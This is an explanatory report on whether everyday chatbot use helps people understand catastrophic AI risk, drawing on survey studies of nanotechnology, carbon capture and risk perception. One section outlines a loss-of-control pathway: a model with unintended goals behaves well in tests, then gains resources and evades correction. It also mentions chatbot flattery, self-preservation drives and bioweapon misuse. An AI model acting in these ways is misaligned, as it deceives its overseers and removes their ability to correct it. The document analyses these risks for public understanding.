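# Everyday use of AI and public understanding of catastrophic AI risk

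## Familiar technology, unfamiliar hazard: the question and its background

Public understanding of catastrophic AI risk is the ability of people outside the field to follow and assess how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Researchers have studied for decades how people form views about new technologies, but much of that work dealt with technologies that few people had heard of and almost nobody had knowingly used. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, mostly through chatbots, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The catastrophes that some experts warn of are not part of that use, and it is an open question whether daily experience of chatbots helps people understand them, gets in the way or makes no difference.

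Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a standard case in the 2000s. *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) reports a survey of 1,014 US adults by the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates. Of these, 42% had heard nothing about nanotechnology and 6% had heard a lot. When asked whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, 51% were not sure. After interviewers read out a short description of possible benefits (stronger products, better treatments) and possible risks (some particles might harm people who breathe them in), only 11% remained unsure. Among those who had heard nothing before the call, the share expecting the risks to outweigh the benefits rose from 4% to 31%. *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, reports another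 survey in which more than 90% gave an opinion without being given a description, although over 80% had heard little or nothing about the subject. Such answers are likely to be pseudo-opinions, which people who know almost nothing about a subject make up on the spot and can change just as quickly.

A daily chatbot user answering a question about AI catastrophe in 2026 has much more experience to draw on. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 96% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI. When the survey asked which type of AI first came to mind, chatbots led with 29%, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, reports that some South African participants in the polling company's question-design interviews used "ChatGPT" to mean AI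 in general. So for many respondents, a question about whether "AI" could wipe out humanity is about a technology they regularly use.

### How many people use AI

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots at all and 24% used them daily. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of the 1,505 US adults Elon University surveyed in May had used a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

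These figures conflict, since fewer people should use something in a given week than use it at all. Growth between February and May explains little of the gap, because at the pace of Elon's series, three months would add two or three points. The two surveys agree to within three points on ChatGPT, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude and Grok, but for Gemini, Google's model, Gottfried and colleagues report 24% and Rainie and Anderson report 38%. Google also puts AI-written summaries above its search results, and 60% of Pew's respondents read such summaries in some search engine. Pew's question asked about chatbots, so people who think of Google's summaries as Gemini might be counted as users by Elon but not by Pew. This is a guess, but it would explain much of the difference.

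Wording also affects comparisons over time. Pew's figure for August 2024 was 33%, but Pew then asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had *ever used* one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they *ever use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up counts as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so the real rise may be steeper than it looks.

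In Gallup's 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, Lau and Nugroho found that people who use AI once a day differ strongly from those who use it many times a day in what they do with it and how they feel about it. Pew found that 8% of US adults use a chatbot about once a day and 16% use one more often. For a study of what hands-on experience teaches, the heaviest users matter more than the headline totals, which include people who have barely touched the technology. Worldwide, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

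### Two kinds of familiarity

This report distinguishes familiarity with the technology, which means knowing AI from one's own use of it, from familiarity with the hazard, which means knowing the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe. A common survey question, how much the respondent has heard or read about AI, does not separate the two. Other technologies show that people can have either kind of familiarity without the other.

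| | Familiar with the hazard | Unfamiliar with the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar with the technology** | Cars: most adults ride in them and know how a crash happens | Fossil fuels for most of the twentieth century: households burned coal and petrol without knowing that the carbon dioxide warms the climate |
| **Unfamiliar with the technology** | Nuclear weapons: hardly anyone has handled one, but most people know what the blast and the fallout do | Nanotechnology in 2007: most people had neither knowingly used it nor heard how it might do harm |

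A chatbot user who has never considered how AI could kill people on a large scale starts in the same cell as the coal-burning household. The dispute is over whether using a chatbot is enough to move that person to the left.

Professional knowledge of AI does not seem to bring an understanding of catastrophic risk automatically. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning about how well they knew various concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. It is central to many arguments about loss of control. About 63% had at most heard of it, against 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical technique. (The abstract says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence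 at all, which does not match the detailed results, but on either figure most respondents did not know the idea.) AI safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than other respondents did and the ordinary machine-learning ones slightly less well. Only about a tenth of those Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship, so the percentages are a poor guide to the profession as a whole, but they do show that a person can build AI systems for a living without knowing the main arguments about how such systems could cause a catastrophe.

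### What a chatbot user could observe

The line between ordinary harm and catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths, but they also counted a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. In the stricter sense, catastrophic AI risk covers mass death, lasting loss of human control and extinction. Its two broad sources are people who misuse AI and AI systems that act on their own.

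One way to misuse AI is to make biological weapons. If a model can guide laboratory work, someone who wants to kill large numbers of people could get past its safeguards and use it to make a pathogen they could not have made alone. Once released, the pathogen could spread faster than health services can contain it. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

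A chatbot user can see part of the first two steps. The model answers questions about biology well, but refuses some of them. The user can learn from a refusal that a safeguard exists, but not whether a determined person could get round it. The later steps happen in other people's laboratories, where the user can't see them.

The loss-of-control pathway begins in training, when a system acquires goals that differ from those its developers intended. It still behaves well in tests, perhaps because it can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for systems to make this distinction. People then give the system access to computers, money and other systems. It uses that access to gain resources and avoid correction, until nobody can stop it.

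Users sometimes meet a small-scale version of the first step, for example when a chatbot flatters them because flattery won approval in training. Some also take part in the third step. A fifth of the language-model users in Elon's survey, and 36% of those under 30, had built their own AI agent, a version of the model set up to carry out tasks for them. Users can't detect the second step through ordinary conversation, however many pleasant exchanges they have, because good behaviour there looks the same whether the goals behind it are good or bad. They could observe the last step only when it was too late.

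### The mental-models approach

The mental-models approach, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began work on around 1990, is the best-developed method for finding out what people understand about a hazard. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates, used to explain and predict what it does. *Risk Communication* (2002), by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, is a do-it-yourself guide to the method, with applications ranging from HIV/AIDS to nuclear power sources on spacecraft. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give a shorter account in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), published in Issues in Science and Technology.

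Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, is the textbook example. Researchers start by working out which decisions people face (whether to test the house, whether to pay for repairs) and which science is relevant to them. They assemble that science into an expert model, usually an influence diagram, in which each factor is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. They then use the diagram to guide open-ended interviews in which people explain the hazard in their own words. A radon problem is easy to fix, but interviewees in the radon study assumed that the gas contaminated a house for years, as toxic waste would, a belief that gives people little reason to buy a test.

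Interviews take a long time, so researchers usually interview only a few dozen people. They then send a confirmatory questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each belief is. Comparing the results with the expert model can reveal gaps in the experts' knowledge as well as the public's. A study in Kenya, for instance, found that consumers rejected disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant, a reason the experts had not known about. Finally, the researchers write a message that fills the important gaps in the public's knowledge. Before releasing it, they test it, for instance by having people say aloud whatever comes to mind as they read, and then revise it and test it again.

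The underlying principle is that a message should tell people what they need to know and do not already know. In the book's second chapter, *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan and colleagues complain that communicators more often ask technical experts what the public ought to hear. The standard notice beneath a chatbot's text box, that AI can make mistakes, has a related weakness because it mentions a risk without explaining how it arises. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of chatbots in health information, cites the mental-models literature for the point that a warning becomes useful when it fits the reader's understanding of how the hazard arises.

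The method's first stage is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree. Experts on radon agreed on the physics, whereas among Field's respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people could always just turn off a system that misbehaved. An expert model of AI catastrophe would therefore need to mark some of its arrows as disputed. Researchers can still use such a model as a standard by checking whether a lay person knows that an arrow is there and what the dispute is about, without requiring them to take a side.

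### Why worry is the wrong yardstick

The same disagreement determines what "help" and "hinder" can sensibly mean. In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates the results for the 1,321 who answered: a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70%. If a year of using a chatbot lowered someone's estimate from 16% to 5%, that person would have moved from the researchers' mean to their median, and nobody could say whether the chatbot had helped or hindered their understanding.

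Researchers can tell whether using AI has helped someone understand catastrophic risk by checking whether the person can lay out the steps of a pathway to catastrophe, say what would have to be true at each step, and recognise evidence that makes a step more or less likely. Perceived danger, meaning how threatening a person says AI is, cannot show this, because someone who can do all of that might still conclude that the risk is negligible, and someone who can't might be terrified because of a film.

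Many studies ask how dangerous people think AI is without testing whether they understand the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is typical. The organisers of a book talk at Harvard asked the audience before and after how large the risk was, how confident they felt about their answer and how much priority the problem deserved. A change in these answers would not show whether people could now explain how the catastrophe might happen. Even when a study also measures knowledge, it is hard to tell whether knowledge leads to worry or the reverse. The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which could be because learning the concepts makes people worry or because worried people seek them out. Public worry is still worth tracking because it can influence governments whether or not people understand the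 risk.

Everyday use of AI could affect public understanding of catastrophic risk in three ways. It may change very little, in which case the findings about nanotechnology and similar cases still apply, and a daily user's answers depend on the pollster's wording about as much as a respondent's did in 2007. It may mislead people, because they assume all AI is like the obliging and sometimes clumsy assistant they know and cannot see how anything like it could be dangerous. Or it may help, because users who have watched these systems do impressive things and fail in strange ways have something to build on when an expert explains the steps they cannot see.

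## The case that findings from earlier technologies still apply

Chatbots are everywhere, but the argument for still applying the older research is that using one gives a person almost no information about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes and cover letters every day for two years has learned what it does well and where it makes mistakes, but not whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen, or whether a system that behaves well in tests would still do so once it controlled money and computers. On those questions, daily users know about as much as Dutch householders knew in 2004 about storing carbon dioxide in coal beds. Many of those householders gave an opinion anyway, and daily users will probably do the same.

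The position also draws on research about familiarity. Polls in the 2000s found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more than everyone else, and many researchers expected support to grow as knowledge spread. A later experiment gave good reason to think these researchers had misread the polls. Anyone who compares AI users with non-users could make the same mistake.

### Opinions made up on the spot

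Carbon capture and storage means trapping carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air and burying it underground. *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture and storage technologies* (de Best-Waldhober and Daamen, 2006) reports a survey of 327 Dutch people in late 2004, 76% of whom had never heard of the idea. Respondents could grade six specific versions of it from 1 to 10 or answer "no opinion". The least known version was pumping carbon dioxide into coal beds and collecting methane from them to use as fuel. Of the 299 people who said they had never heard of it, 183 graded it.

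The respondents graded the same six options again within twelve minutes, this time with two sentences of information about each. Someone with a settled view would give much the same grade both times. The correlation between the two grades ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the first grade predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean it did not predict it at all. Squaring those figures shows that the first grade accounted for between 10% and 23% of the variation in the second. (The report's figure is 9%, slightly less than its own correlations imply.) The average grade for the coal-bed scheme rose from 5.6 to 6.5 after respondents were given the information.

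Changing your mind after new information can be sensible, so de Best-Waldhober and Daamen surveyed another 300 people a year later and gave them an irritating, irrelevant task instead of the information. Four of the six average grades fell, which the researchers attributed to bad mood, though that is a guess and the largest fall was only 0.16 of a grade. They compared only the averages in this group, so it is hard to say how much individual answers change when people have read nothing new. The original survey does show that two sentences were enough to change most of the grades.

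De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call these answers pseudo-opinions and trace the idea to Philip Converse's work in 1964. In a well-known 1980 study, Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a law that did not exist. A substantial part of the sample gave a view, and some views were strong.

The Dutch survey also contains an incidental result about everyday use. Nearly all the respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, and 97% knew that strengthening it would raise the earth's temperature. Only 57% knew that producing energy from gas releases carbon dioxide, even though most Dutch homes ran on gas. Using the fuel every day had not taught the others how it contributes to warming. People learned this better by reading. In a separate group of 995 people who worked through a long questionnaire that included information checked by experts, 96% got the same question right. When asked whether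 carbon dioxide stored underground adds to the greenhouse effect, 47% of the first group and 90% of the second answered correctly. The second group answered soon after reading, so their scores do not show how long the knowledge lasted.

Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, was even more obscure. Mercer, Keith and Sharp (2011), in *Public understanding of solar radiation management*, surveyed 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in late 2010. They excluded the 6.8% who seemed to have looked up the answers online. A fifth of the rest said they had heard of geoengineering, and 8% could define it. Asked whether geoengineering should be used against global warming, 49% were unsure. After they read a few bullet points on how it might work and its benefits and risks, 25% were unsure. Of those who answered both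 times, 20% had become more supportive and 21% less.

Mercer and colleagues reasonably took that balance as a sign that their text was fair. It also means that a pollster who compared only the averages would have seen almost no movement, even though about four in ten people changed their answer within a single sitting. The other 60% kept theirs, so it would be wrong to dismiss every answer to an unfamiliar question as noise.

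Mercer and colleagues thought the public knew more than experts assumed, partly because 45% of respondents could define "climate engineering", another name for the same thing. But they suspected that many of these respondents had worked out the meaning from the two words. Similarly, people can say roughly what "losing control of AI" would mean without knowing any of the steps by which it could happen, so a pollster who hears a sensible paraphrase may overestimate what the respondent knows.

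If this reasoning is right, a poll on whether AI could wipe out humanity largely records answers that people put together during the interview. Field's survey supports this argument. It suggests that building AI systems doesn't reliably teach people the case for worrying about loss of control, so asking a chatbot to plan a holiday is unlikely to teach it either.

### Why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it

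The discussion started with polls, including a 2004 telephone survey of 1,536 US adults, which Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public* lists among the early American studies, and the yearly surveys by Peter D. Hart Research Associates. These polls suggested that people come to support a technology as they learn more about it, a claim that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls the familiarity hypothesis. That article is the published report of an experiment designed to test the claim. A working paper by Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gives a fuller account.

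In December 2006, the researchers surveyed about 1,850 US adults from a standing online panel. All of them read a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 1,500 read nothing more. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs adapted from Hart's surveys, in random order: one on possible benefits and one on possible risks, such as inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether they would be slightly or much greater.

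Hart's interviewers had questioned the same people before and after reading them a description. Kahan and colleagues compared two separate groups because someone who has just heard new information may change their answer to seem open-minded.

The group that read nothing more repeated the pattern in the polls. Of those who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. (The working paper's text reverses the first result, but its table is correct.) Only 13% of the people who had heard little or nothing said they were unsure. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a companion paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues on the same experiment, found that respondents' gut feelings about nanotechnology, good or bad, explained more of the differences in their answers than anything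 else the researchers had measured.

If learning about nanotechnology made people like it, reading the two paragraphs should have moved uninformed people towards the views of the informed. On a four-point scale where higher scores mean more benefit, people who knew little or nothing averaged 2.51 whether or not they read the paragraphs. People who already knew about nanotechnology averaged 3.23 without the paragraphs and 3.11 with them. Fewer than 300 uninformed people read the paragraphs, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight shift, but it would almost certainly have detected one that closed most of the 0.72 gap between the two groups.

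The average stayed the same because readers moved in opposite directions. After reading, people with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to dislike restrictions on business, moved towards seeing benefits, and people with egalitarian and communitarian values moved about as far towards seeing risks. This matters for the familiarity hypothesis because the same two paragraphs had no common effect. However, someone who has followed a subject for years has read far more than two paragraphs, and the experiment cannot rule out that long study makes people more favourable.

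Another result was that people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about unrelated things, including nuclear power, guns in private hands, gay marriage and mad cow disease. Reading about nanoparticles can't have made them less worried about mad cow disease. It is much more likely that they worried less in general, or at least about this kind of thing, and that whatever made them less worried also led them to read about new technologies. Kahan said in *Nanotechnology*, Pew Charitable Trusts' summary of the research, that the pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect".

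People who already like a technology choose to learn about it or use it, so they differ from everyone else before the learning or use has any effect. This self-selection is also a problem in any poll that compares AI users with non-users.

The evidence on which trait determines who becomes familiar with nanotechnology is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. On its website, the Cultural Cognition Project, the Yale-based group behind the experiment, describes a pro-technology outlook as a strong predictor of familiarity. But in the working paper's estimates, a white person with communitarian values had about a 15% chance of having heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, compared with about 18% for a white person with individualistic values. Education and sex made far more difference. Among white individualists with a doctorate, the figure was 41% for women and 63% for men. A hierarchical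 outlook, which made people more favourable to nanotechnology when they read about it, was associated with slightly less familiarity on its own and with more only in combination with individualism. Together, all the traits explained only a small part of the variation in familiarity.

Values probably played some part in leading people both to learn about nanotechnology and to like it, but they were not the main reason some people knew about it and others didn't. The argument about AI does not depend on values, because any trait that leads people both to take up a technology and to worry less about it would produce the same pattern. That trait could equally be education, age, sex or an office job.

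Later surveys also found the correlation. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports an Australian survey in which perceived risk fell steadily as familiarity rose from none to moderate, and the trend remained after adjusting for age and sex. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, describes online surveys in Germany and France in which awareness was still associated with favourable views after the researchers adjusted for several other possible explanations, including general attitudes to science. These results count against treating the whole correlation as an illusion, but they don't show that learning caused the support, because statistical adjustment can only remove the influence of traits the researchers measured.

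Besley also points out that most of these studies asked people how much they had heard and did not test what they knew. In *The Perceived Familiarity Gap Hypothesis*, a study of nanotechnology in Singapore, Lee and Ho treat the feeling of familiarity as separate from factual knowledge, and cite research in which attention to the media affected the two differently. This distinction strengthens the case for applying the old findings to AI, because daily use of a chatbot could easily make people feel they know AI, and so make them readier to answer a question about catastrophe, without teaching them anything about it.

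### Which assumptions hold for AI

Researchers liked studying nanotechnology because people had few existing ideas about it. Lee and Ho chose it over stem cells and nuclear power because controversy had already brought those subjects heavy press coverage, and the public had probably formed attitudes to them. Nanotechnology was at the stage where the public knows little, the media mostly report benefits and only experts talk about risks. AI has left that stage, so each finding has to be checked against the conditions that produced it.

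| Finding | What it assumed | Does this hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people had barely heard of the subject | Little media coverage | **Fails** for AI in general, which 96% of US adults have heard at least a little about. Having heard warnings of catastrophe is still a long way from knowing the steps |
| People gave unstable opinions | No direct experience | **Fails** for the technology, which about half of US adults use in the form of chatbots. Holds for the hazard |
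| People gave unstable opinions | No formed attitude | **Probably fails** for AI in general. Uncertain for catastrophe |
| Learning about the technology did not produce support | Familiarity means having heard or read about it | **Fails** for users. Holds for how people learn about the hazard |
| Learning about the technology did not produce support | No personal benefit to protect | **Fails** for anyone who relies on AI at work or enjoys using it |
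| Self-selection explains why familiar people were favourable | The familiar are an unusual minority | **Weaker**, because users are now about half the population. Still plausible for the heaviest users |

"No direct experience" needs some qualification even for nanotechnology. According to Besley, manufacturers of more than 1,000 consumer products said by mid-2010 that they used it, and the descriptions that Kahan and colleagues gave their respondents mentioned sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing. Many people had therefore used nanotechnology without knowing it. In the yearly US surveys, the share who had heard nothing about it was 42% in 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009, with little trend even as such products reached the shops. This kind of exposure evidently taught people very little, but it is a poor match for chatbots, because people know when they are talking to one and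 pay attention to what it does.

Four of the six assumptions do not hold at all for people who use AI, which seems to weaken the case that earlier findings still apply. Its defenders can reply that most of these failures concern the technology rather than the hazard in question. A respondent can have firm views on whether ChatGPT writes good emails but none on whether a future system would resist being switched off.

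This is a fair reply for direct experience and media coverage, but it works less well for formed attitudes. The Dutch researchers recognised pseudo-opinions by their instability. Someone who uses AI every day may have a stable general attitude to it and fall back on that attitude whenever a pollster mentions catastrophe. They would then give the same answer twelve minutes or twelve months later, even if they knew no more about the hazard than the Dutch respondents knew about coal beds. So for AI, asking the same question twice is no longer a good test of whether an answer rests on knowledge, although a changed answer would still be a warning sign. An interviewer would have to ask people what they think would happen, step by step.

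Personal benefit also matters. The Dutch respondents had nothing in particular to lose if carbon capture turned out to be dangerous, but a student who relies on a chatbot for every essay would rather not hear that AI is dangerous. The studies of nanotechnology, carbon capture and geoengineering don't show how people judge a hazard from a technology they already depend on.

### Hearing about a technology and using it

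Critics of the position can object that participants in the nanotechnology experiment did not use the technology. Kahan and colleagues counted people as familiar with the subject if they said they had heard some or a lot about it. Participants learned about it by reading two paragraphs in a ten-minute online survey of about fifty questions. A daily chatbot user spends hours with the technology, tries things, gets surprised and adjusts. It is quite possible that reading about a technology has no consistent effect on people but using it has a large one.

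Some nanotechnology research gives the objection a little support, because people who already knew something about the subject responded differently to information. Researchers at NC State and Arizona State University surveyed Americans about using nanotechnology in medicine and to enhance the human body. When they described the risks as well as the benefits, support rose among people who had heard of nanotechnology before and fell slightly among those who had not. However, people weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so the survey can't show that prior knowledge caused the difference.

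*Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation toward Familiar and Unfamiliar Attitude Objects* compares attitudes to nanotechnology products with attitudes to their conventional counterparts. Feelings mattered more for the unfamiliar products and thoughts mattered more for the familiar ones, which suggests that people judge familiar technologies somewhat differently. But this difference was very small compared with the large influence that both feelings and thoughts had on attitudes to either kind of product.

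Defenders of the position can reasonably argue that everyday use gives people no direct experience of an AI catastrophe. Daily users learn about engineered pathogens or systems that conceal their goals from a few paragraphs somebody else has written, as people in 2006 learned about particles in the lungs. The experiment closely matches that kind of learning, and its result gives reason to doubt that a short, balanced explanation of AI risk would move the whole public in one direction.

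Self-selection also remains a problem. If the people who use AI most were relaxed about it from the start, a poll will show that users worry less, whether or not using it has changed anyone's mind. Researchers can avoid this by assigning people to use a chatbot rather than letting them choose, and recent experiments have begun to do so.

However, this answer assumes that nothing a person learns from using a chatbot affects how they respond to an explanation of the hazard. Users encounter refusals, flattery and odd mistakes, and some have given an AI agent access to their files. They may find it easier than people who have never used AI to follow an explanation of how training can produce a system with the wrong goals, or they may find it harder to believe. Kahan and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that familiarity makes people support a technology, but their nanotechnology experiment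 can't settle whether using a technology helps people understand its dangers. They asked participants only whether risks or benefits would be greater and never tested whether they understood how nanotechnology might cause harm.

The evidence therefore supports the position much better as a claim about what people don't know than as a claim that use makes no difference. Researchers could test the position by comparing daily users and non-users who have similar education and similar attitudes to technology. If it is right, both groups should be equally bad at laying out the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe, and the same explanation should help them equally. If users are consistently worse or better at laying out those steps, then experience of the technology has an effect that the studies of nanotechnology, carbon capture and geoengineering could not have detected.

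## The case that daily use misleads people about catastrophic risk

If daily users turn out to be worse than non-users at explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe, they must be drawing the wrong lessons from using it. Long before anyone had a chatbot, psychologists described several ways this could happen. People tend to act as if rare events they have never experienced won't happen, they rate things they like as less risky, and they find familiar dangers less threatening than unfamiliar ones. Some people who work with AI say instead that most users have seen only a weak version of the technology and judge the rest by it.

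Using a chatbot misleads someone about catastrophic risk only if it changes their view of that risk in a way their experience does not justify. Showing that users worry less is therefore not enough to support this position.

### Rare events people have never met

In most studies of risky choice, researchers tell people the odds. In everyday life, people usually have to judge the odds from what has happened to them so far, and psychologists call the resulting choices decisions from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read a description of each problem, such as a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The other half saw two buttons and no odds. Each click showed one outcome drawn from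 that button's option, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money, at two cents a point.

Of the six problems, this one is the most like a catastrophe, because the gamble carries a small chance of a large loss. The gamble also loses slightly more on average than the sure loss. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had only clicked. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if students who learned by clicking gave rare outcomes too little weight.

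These students made a median of only 15 draws, split between two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss will miss the loss almost half the time. Overall, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

Later studies found a smaller effect. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average difference of 9.7 points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the example above, but nearly disappeared on the first measure when both options were risky. In 36% of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, they chose without having seen every possible outcome.

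Researchers have disagreed about whether people in these experiments only lack information or also give too little weight to the information they have. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explained the difference, since people who rarely see an event have no reason to expect it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that small samples don't fully explain it. Wulff and colleagues' results partly support both sides: small samples were the largest cause, but some difference remained in studies that nearly eliminated sampling error. The answer affects how to correct AI users' mistakes about risk. Explaining the hazard should be enough if users only lack information, but if they also discount whatever they have not lived through, they may understand the explanation and still not take it seriously.

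These gambles differ greatly from AI risk. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and the rarest one they used came up once in 40 draws. Wulff and colleagues found that the difference grew as outcomes became rarer, at least when one option was safe, so the effect may be stronger for a catastrophe. However, the students chose gambles whose results they would bear themselves, whereas one person's decision to keep using a chatbot hardly changes the odds of an AI catastrophe. The relevant judgment for AI is the person's opinion about what companies and governments should do. The experiments recorded choices, so applying them to AI assumes that opinions about a hazard go wrong in the same way.

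### What 1,000 safe conversations can show

The statistical part of the argument does not depend on the psychology. Suppose a chatbot fails seriously in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,000 in a year, and the chance that all of them go well is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

After 1,000 safe conversations in a row, a user can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, or 1 in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 0.003.

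| Safe conversations in a row | Chance of this record if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 | Failure rates it rules out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Above 3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | Above 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 37% | Above 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | Above 0.01% |

At three conversations a day, it would take 27 years to reach the last row.

The failure would still be common across the whole population. Bengio and colleagues report 700 million weekly users. Even if each had only one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 70,000 times a week, though almost everyone could truthfully say it had never happened to them.

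Hertwig and colleagues give a medical parallel. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, so a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one. The doctor can check that experience against the official figure, but a chatbot user who tries to do the same for AI catastrophe will find only expert estimates, which differ enormously.

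The calculation also assumes that users would notice a failure and that each conversation is an equally good test. Neither assumption is reliable, because a system with bad goals can behave well in conversation, and a thousand requests for recipes test the chatbot only on recipes.

Many of the catastrophes that experts warn of involve systems that companies have not yet built or released. Today's chatbots would help people with their cover letters equally well whether those future systems were going to be dangerous or harmless, so even a million pleasant conversations are not direct evidence for either. Today's systems can provide indirect evidence, because companies will probably train their successors in similar ways, and a flaw that training produces now could return in a more capable system. But a run of conversations in which nothing went wrong is weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

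A user's safe experience justifies concluding only that the chatbot rarely fails at the things that user asks of it. According to this argument, users go further and conclude that AI is safe. The arithmetic shows that this would be a mistake, but it doesn't measure how many people make it.

### Liking a technology and getting used to it

A chatbot that helps someone write a difficult letter or understand a diagnosis is likely to leave them with a good feeling about AI. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that people use such feelings as a shortcut, judging both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it instead of working out each separately. This would explain why people tend to rate beneficial things as low in risk, even though risk and benefit often go together in reality because few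 societies tolerate something that is dangerous and has no benefit.

In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants. Some had about five seconds for each rating, while the others took as long as they liked. If people fall back on their feelings when rushed, the rushed students' ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed, and they were. The average correlation was −0.37 for the rushed students and −0.12 for the others. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk ratings fell at a constant rate as benefit ratings rose.

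The second experiment is more relevant to AI. US students read short texts on either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their ratings of its risk. They also raised their ratings of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02 on a ten-point scale, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. Only half the texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction, and the other rating moved as the theory predicted in only 45% of those cases.

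For AI, the question is whether evidence of benefit lowers perceived risk. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and found that it did, by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. Texts that played down the benefits did not make people think the technologies were riskier. Efendic and colleagues note that neither their results nor the original ones prove that feelings are the cause. People might instead reason that a technology so many others rely on must be fairly safe.

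This effect is modest, but it came from a single paragraph. Daily users get much more evidence of benefit, and get it first-hand, so the effect on them might be larger, or it might level off after the first week. It is also uncertain which risks they would see differently. The participants rated how risky each technology was in general. An AI user answering that question might be thinking of wrong answers or lost jobs, and could come to worry less about those without changing their view of extinction.

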